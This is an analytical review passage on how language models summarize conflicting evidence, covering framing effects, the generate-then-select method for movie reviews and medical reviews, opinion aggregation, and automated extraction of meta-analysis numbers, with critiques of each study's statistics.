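Models are also sensitive to how the user words a question. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, positive and negative versions of the same questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Both versions came with the same trial abstracts. A separate model judged that the two answers reported the same direction of effect 72.0 percent of the time.

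The researchers also asked the positive version twice, and those answers agreed only 76.2 percent of the time, so framing reduced agreement by about four points. Some of the disagreement between identical questions may come from errors by the judging model. Without these repeats, all the disagreement between differently framed questions would have looked like an effect of framing, which is why the missing control in the GPT-4 order test matters. Framing had a larger effect, nearly eight points, in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view.

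The third study, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models question implausible evidence. The researchers took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, and replaced the real treatments in the questions and trial reports with substitutes that included invented words, unrelated medicines, everyday objects such as a bowling ball, and toxic substances such as mustard gas. Nine models mostly accepted the altered reports and answered as if the replacements were real treatments. Even when the prompt told them to be skeptical, the average increase in "uncertain" answers was below 13 percentage points for every model.

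The models generally followed what the trials reported, so this is not a failure to aggregate. Mo and colleagues did not argue that models should always reject surprising evidence, since faithfulness to sources is usually desirable. They tried having another model flag implausible or dangerous evidence in advance. The two models they tested this on became slightly more cautious but still tended to accept the reports.

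## The proposed fix: generate several summaries, then select one or abstain

A summarizer normally outputs the text it rates most probable, even if another version would convey the overall result better. DeYoung and colleagues proposed generate-then-select, which produces several candidate summaries, chooses among them, and can abstain if none matches the expected result. This method does not require retraining the summarizer, but it needs a separate model that can measure the property of interest.

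### How the method works

The candidates need to differ enough to offer a real choice. Ordinary beam search builds a summary one token at a time while keeping the few most probable partial texts, and the finished versions are often nearly identical. The authors therefore used diverse beam search, which divides the candidates into groups and penalizes tokens that make one group's text resemble another's:

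adjusted score = log p(next token) − 0.5 × similarity to the other groups' texts

They used five groups with one candidate each. For GPT-4, they instead sampled five responses at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness in the choice of words. They left out QT and PlanSum, which did not suit this kind of search.

Next, the system estimates what the summary should convey. For films, a version of BERT trained on IMDb reviews classifies each critic's review as positive or negative, and the share of positive reviews becomes the target. For medical questions, RobotReviewer classifies each trial by whether it reports a significant effect, and the majority classification becomes the target.

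The measurement models from the earlier experiments then score the candidates. For films, the system picks the candidate whose sentiment is closest to the target. For medical reviews, it picks the most probable candidate that agrees with the majority of trials, and abstains if none does. The authors let the system abstain only for medical reviews, where a misleading summary could do more harm.

Their worked example is the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, with a target of 0.37. BERT scored the five candidates at 0.243, 0.429, 0.288, 0.434 and 0.406. Their distances from the target are 0.127, 0.059, 0.082, 0.064 and 0.036, so the system picks the last candidate.

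As printed in the paper, the winning summary repeats the fourth candidate word for word, then adds "The script" and breaks off. This fragment lowered the score BERT gave it by 0.028, which was enough to beat the complete version. Readers would learn the same thing from both and would presumably prefer the finished one. BERT's typical error is about 0.15, so such small differences between candidates mean little.

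### Results on films

The table shows how closely summaries from some of the systems tracked the Tomatometer. In the last column, the authors used the true Tomatometer score as the target instead of an estimate from the reviews.

| System | R²: one summary | R²: ordinary beam search, then selection | R²: diverse candidates, then selection | R²: diverse candidates, true score as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
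| GPT-4 | 0.808 | n/a | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.685 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.597 | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.863 |
| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.649 | 0.694 | 0.799 |
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.723 |

Selecting from diverse candidates raised R² for all 13 systems tested. Seven systems then scored above the human-written summaries (0.697), whereas only GPT-4 had before. ROUGE-1 usually fell slightly, by no more than 0.022.

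GPT-4 hardly improved until the true score replaced the estimated target. Its five responses must therefore have included some that scored better on measured sentiment, but the estimated target was not accurate enough to identify them.

Much of the benefit came from selection itself. PRIMERA's R² rose by 0.077 when the system chose among ordinary beam search candidates, and by another 0.064 with diverse ones. Diverse candidates did better for all ten systems with distinct published results, although the difference for Longformer was only 0.003.

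### Would readers notice the difference?

The same BERT model selects the film summaries and grades them. This inflates the results, because selection favors summaries whose scores BERT's errors have moved closer to the target. Suppose that five summaries all convey exactly the right verdict, and that BERT's errors on them are independent and normally distributed. Choosing the summary that BERT scores closest to the true value would cut the mean squared error by more than 90 percent, even though that summary is no more accurate than the others. Errors on similar summaries are probably correlated, so the real inflation should be smaller, but we can't tell from the published R² values how much of the improvement is genuine.

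The authors' best answer to this objection is a blind comparison. Two of them read 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries, one from the ordinary method and one from the new, and judged which better matched the sentiment of the human-written summary. They preferred the new method's summaries significantly more often (p = 0.003). Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

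So people can see at least some of the improvement. But the authors drew the pairs from the fifth of films where BERT's scores for the two summaries differed most, so the result is weak evidence about a typical film. They did not publish how often they preferred each method. If they used a simple two-sided sign test without ties, p = 0.003 would correspond to roughly 65 preferences against 35. A stronger test would use outside readers and a random sample of all films.

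### Results on medical reviews

The table compares the original medical summaries with those chosen from diverse candidates. The scores after selection cover only the reviews for which the system gave an answer.

| System | Macro-F1: before | Macro-F1: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Abstained | Abstained with true result as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 41.0% |
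| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.633 | 71.4% | 67.6% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.538 | 0.660 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 35.8% | 17.7% |
| AceSum | 0.532 | 0.562 | 55.0% | 57.3% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 0.617 | 64.4% | 66.3% | 28.3% | 18.0% |

Macro-F1 rose for every system, but GPT-4 abstained on 45 percent of cases and was no more accurate on the rest, about the same result as abstaining at random. Across 360 reviews, abstaining would have avoided about 58 wrong answers but lost about 104 correct ones.

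The gains are also hard to attribute to better summaries. Every summary the system outputs agrees with the majority of trials according to RobotReviewer, which also does the grading. The scores after selection therefore measure how often the majority vote matched the meta-analysis, and the summarizer affects only which reviews receive an answer.

AceSum answered 91 percent of the reviews, so its results are the best indication of how accurate the vote was. Its 57.3 percent accuracy implies that the vote was right for between 52 and 61 percent of all the reviews, depending on the ones AceSum skipped. The vote does carry some information, since AceSum's macro-F1 is well above that of always answering "no effect." But always answering "no effect" would have been right more often (68.6 percent), so the vote is a poor target.

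A majority vote can also contradict the pooled result it is meant to predict. In the earlier example of three trials that are significant only when pooled, the vote would be "no effect." Generate-then-select would then reject a summary that correctly reported an effect and output one that reported none. The reviews in the development set average only 3.4 trials, so one misclassified trial can easily change the vote.

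Knowing the true result did not help GPT-4 much. None of its five candidates matched the true result in 41 percent of cases, although its single summaries had been wrong in only 36 percent. Its candidates probably tended to reach the same conclusion, which left little to choose from. The other systems abstained less, but they did not necessarily synthesize better. A model that chose "effect" or "no effect" at random for each of five candidates would match the true result at least once 97 percent of the time.

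The authors wrote that diverse candidates improved both classification and abstention. On the medical reviews, only the improvement in abstention was clear. All 12 systems tested with both kinds of search abstained less with diverse candidates, but 11 were less accurate on the reviews they answered, and eight had a lower macro-F1. PRIMERA's abstention rate, for example, fell from 43.6 to 28.3 percent, while its accuracy fell from 70.4 to 66.3 percent.

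The authors acknowledged that their method picks the best available summary without improving the model that writes it. It also selects for one property at a time, possibly at the expense of others. A medical summary could pass the check by reporting a significant effect and still exaggerate its size or leave out the treatment's harms.

### Merging opinions before writing

An alternative is to work out the overall result first and use the language model only to put it into words. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues tried this on the Rotten Tomatoes collection in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, extracted each critic's opinion of seven aspects of a film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. A program merged the opinions, and a language model turned the result into a summary.

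They compared this with Fusion-of-N, which prompts the model to combine all the reviews in a single step. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including whether they expressed disagreements (contrast) and whether they reflected how common each opinion was (prevalence).

| Model writing the summary | Contrast: single step | Contrast: merged first | Prevalence: single step | Prevalence: merged first |
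|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |

Aghaebe and colleagues concluded that strong models such as GPT-5 can do well without a separate merging step, while weaker ones cannot. The results for the two LLaMA models support this, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B did as well as GPT-5 in a single step, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. In the paper's example, both LLaMA models responded to the single-step prompt with code or programming instructions instead of a summary, so some of their low scores reflect a failure to do the task. The merged version was also much easier for them, because a 72-billion-parameter model had already processed the reviews.

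For GPT-5, merging improved the score for keeping opinions positive or negative as the critics had expressed them (from 7.06 to 7.60) but reduced the score for contrast. The merging rule may explain why. It considers every possible combination of positive and negative verdicts on the seven aspects and chooses the one with the smallest total distance from the critics' opinions. If critic c rates an aspect s_c, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and n critics mention it, the two possible verdicts have these distances:

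distance of "positive" = Σ(1 − s_c) = n − Σs_c

distance of "negative" = Σs_c

The total distance is the sum of the distances for each aspect, and no constraint links one aspect to another, so the program can minimize each distance separately. It chooses "positive" whenever the average rating is above one half. If the ratings are all 0 or 1, this is a majority vote on each aspect, with ties counted as 0.5.

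The researchers described their method as an alternative to "collapsing disagreement through majority voting," but as implemented it does much the same thing. If 50 critics praise a script and 44 criticize it, the merged verdict is "positive," just as if all 94 had praised it. The model writing the summary gets no indication that the critics disagreed. Passing on the share of positive opinions for each aspect would preserve this information.

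The other models received the same kind of verdicts and still scored above 6 for contrast. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts between aspects, such as strong acting and a weak script, which differ from disagreement among critics. The study did not compare its summaries with the Tomatometer, so its scores cannot show whether merging works better than generate-then-select.

### Calculating the pooled result outside the model

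For clinical trials, ordinary software can calculate the expected result exactly if it has the right numbers. Wallace and Marshall helped develop this approach with Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues in *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024). The language model first classifies an outcome as binary, such as death, or continuous, such as blood pressure. For binary outcomes, it then extracts the number of events and patients in each group. For continuous outcomes, it extracts the means, standard deviations and group sizes. Statistical software calculates each trial's effect and pools the results. The researchers divided the work this way because language models were then unreliable at arithmetic, and because users could check the extracted numbers. The models they tested did much worse on continuous outcomes than on binary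 ones.

A pooled result calculated this way could also replace the majority vote in generate-then-select. The system would then check each candidate summary against a weighted estimate instead of a count of significant trials.

Numbers are also a better basis than text for judging individual trials. *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of deciding whether a trial favored the treatment, favored the control or was inconclusive. A small model that inferred the answer from retrieved passages had an F1 of 58.8 percent. When the same model extracted the numbers and a program derived the answer from the confidence interval, F1 was 65.4 percent, and special training raised it to 80.1 percent. The trained model extracted every number correctly in 42.2 percent of cases,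 but only 24 percent of its extraction errors changed the trial's conclusion. Extraction errors matter more when trials are pooled, because even an error that leaves a trial's conclusion unchanged can shift the combined estimate.

More recent systems automate the whole calculation. In *AUTOFOREST*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract the numbers and a standard statistics package to pool them. They tested the system on 32 analyses from Cochrane reviews with four clinical experts and four graduate students. The experts extracted 45.8 percent of the data correctly by hand. On the analyses assigned to them, the system alone extracted 82.5 percent correctly, and the experts' corrections raised this to 90.2 percent. With the system, the experts' average time fell from 70 minutes to 30.

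These figures are rough because there were only eight participants. The experts' low score by hand suggests that the task was unfamiliar or that the conditions differed from those of a real review team. At 82.5 percent accuracy, many analyses would also contain an error. An analysis of two trials with a binary outcome requires eight numbers, and if errors were independent, all eight would be right only about 21 percent of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the true share should be higher.

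An automated review can also extract an accurate number for the wrong outcome. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated review of surgery to remove clots after large strokes. The review needed deaths within 90 days, but a general-purpose agent called OpenHands took deaths in hospital from one trial (42 of 178 patients with surgery and 44 of 174 without). The correct figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. Both sets give a risk ratio of about 0.93, so the mistake is easy to miss. But the hospital figures include fewer deaths, which makes the estimate less precise and would roughly halve the trial's weight in an inverse-variance analysis.

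Xie and colleagues built a system to prevent such mix-ups by attaching the comparison, population, outcome and time point to every result. It extracted complete results with an F1 of 86.3 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for Codex, another general-purpose agent. The difference is small, so general-purpose agents may already be nearly as good at this step.

Automated systems vary in how closely their results agree with published meta-analyses. *LUMEN* (2026) reports that one system's pooled estimates were in the same direction as the published ones for selected outcomes in two test reviews. In one of the reviews, the system's hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups, were within 1 percent of the published values.

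The match was looser in *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026). Its system searched for studies on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, mostly written by people. It found a significant standardized effect of 0.143 (p < 0.001), while the published meta-analysis had found 0.020. The researchers considered this close agreement because the difference was below 0.2, but many readers would see a small advantage in the first figure and almost none in the second. The system had missed two of the seven studies in the published analysis and added three others, one of which did not measure persuasion. The choice of studies may not explain the whole difference, because even for seven effect sizes that both analyses included, the values had a correlation of only 0.69.
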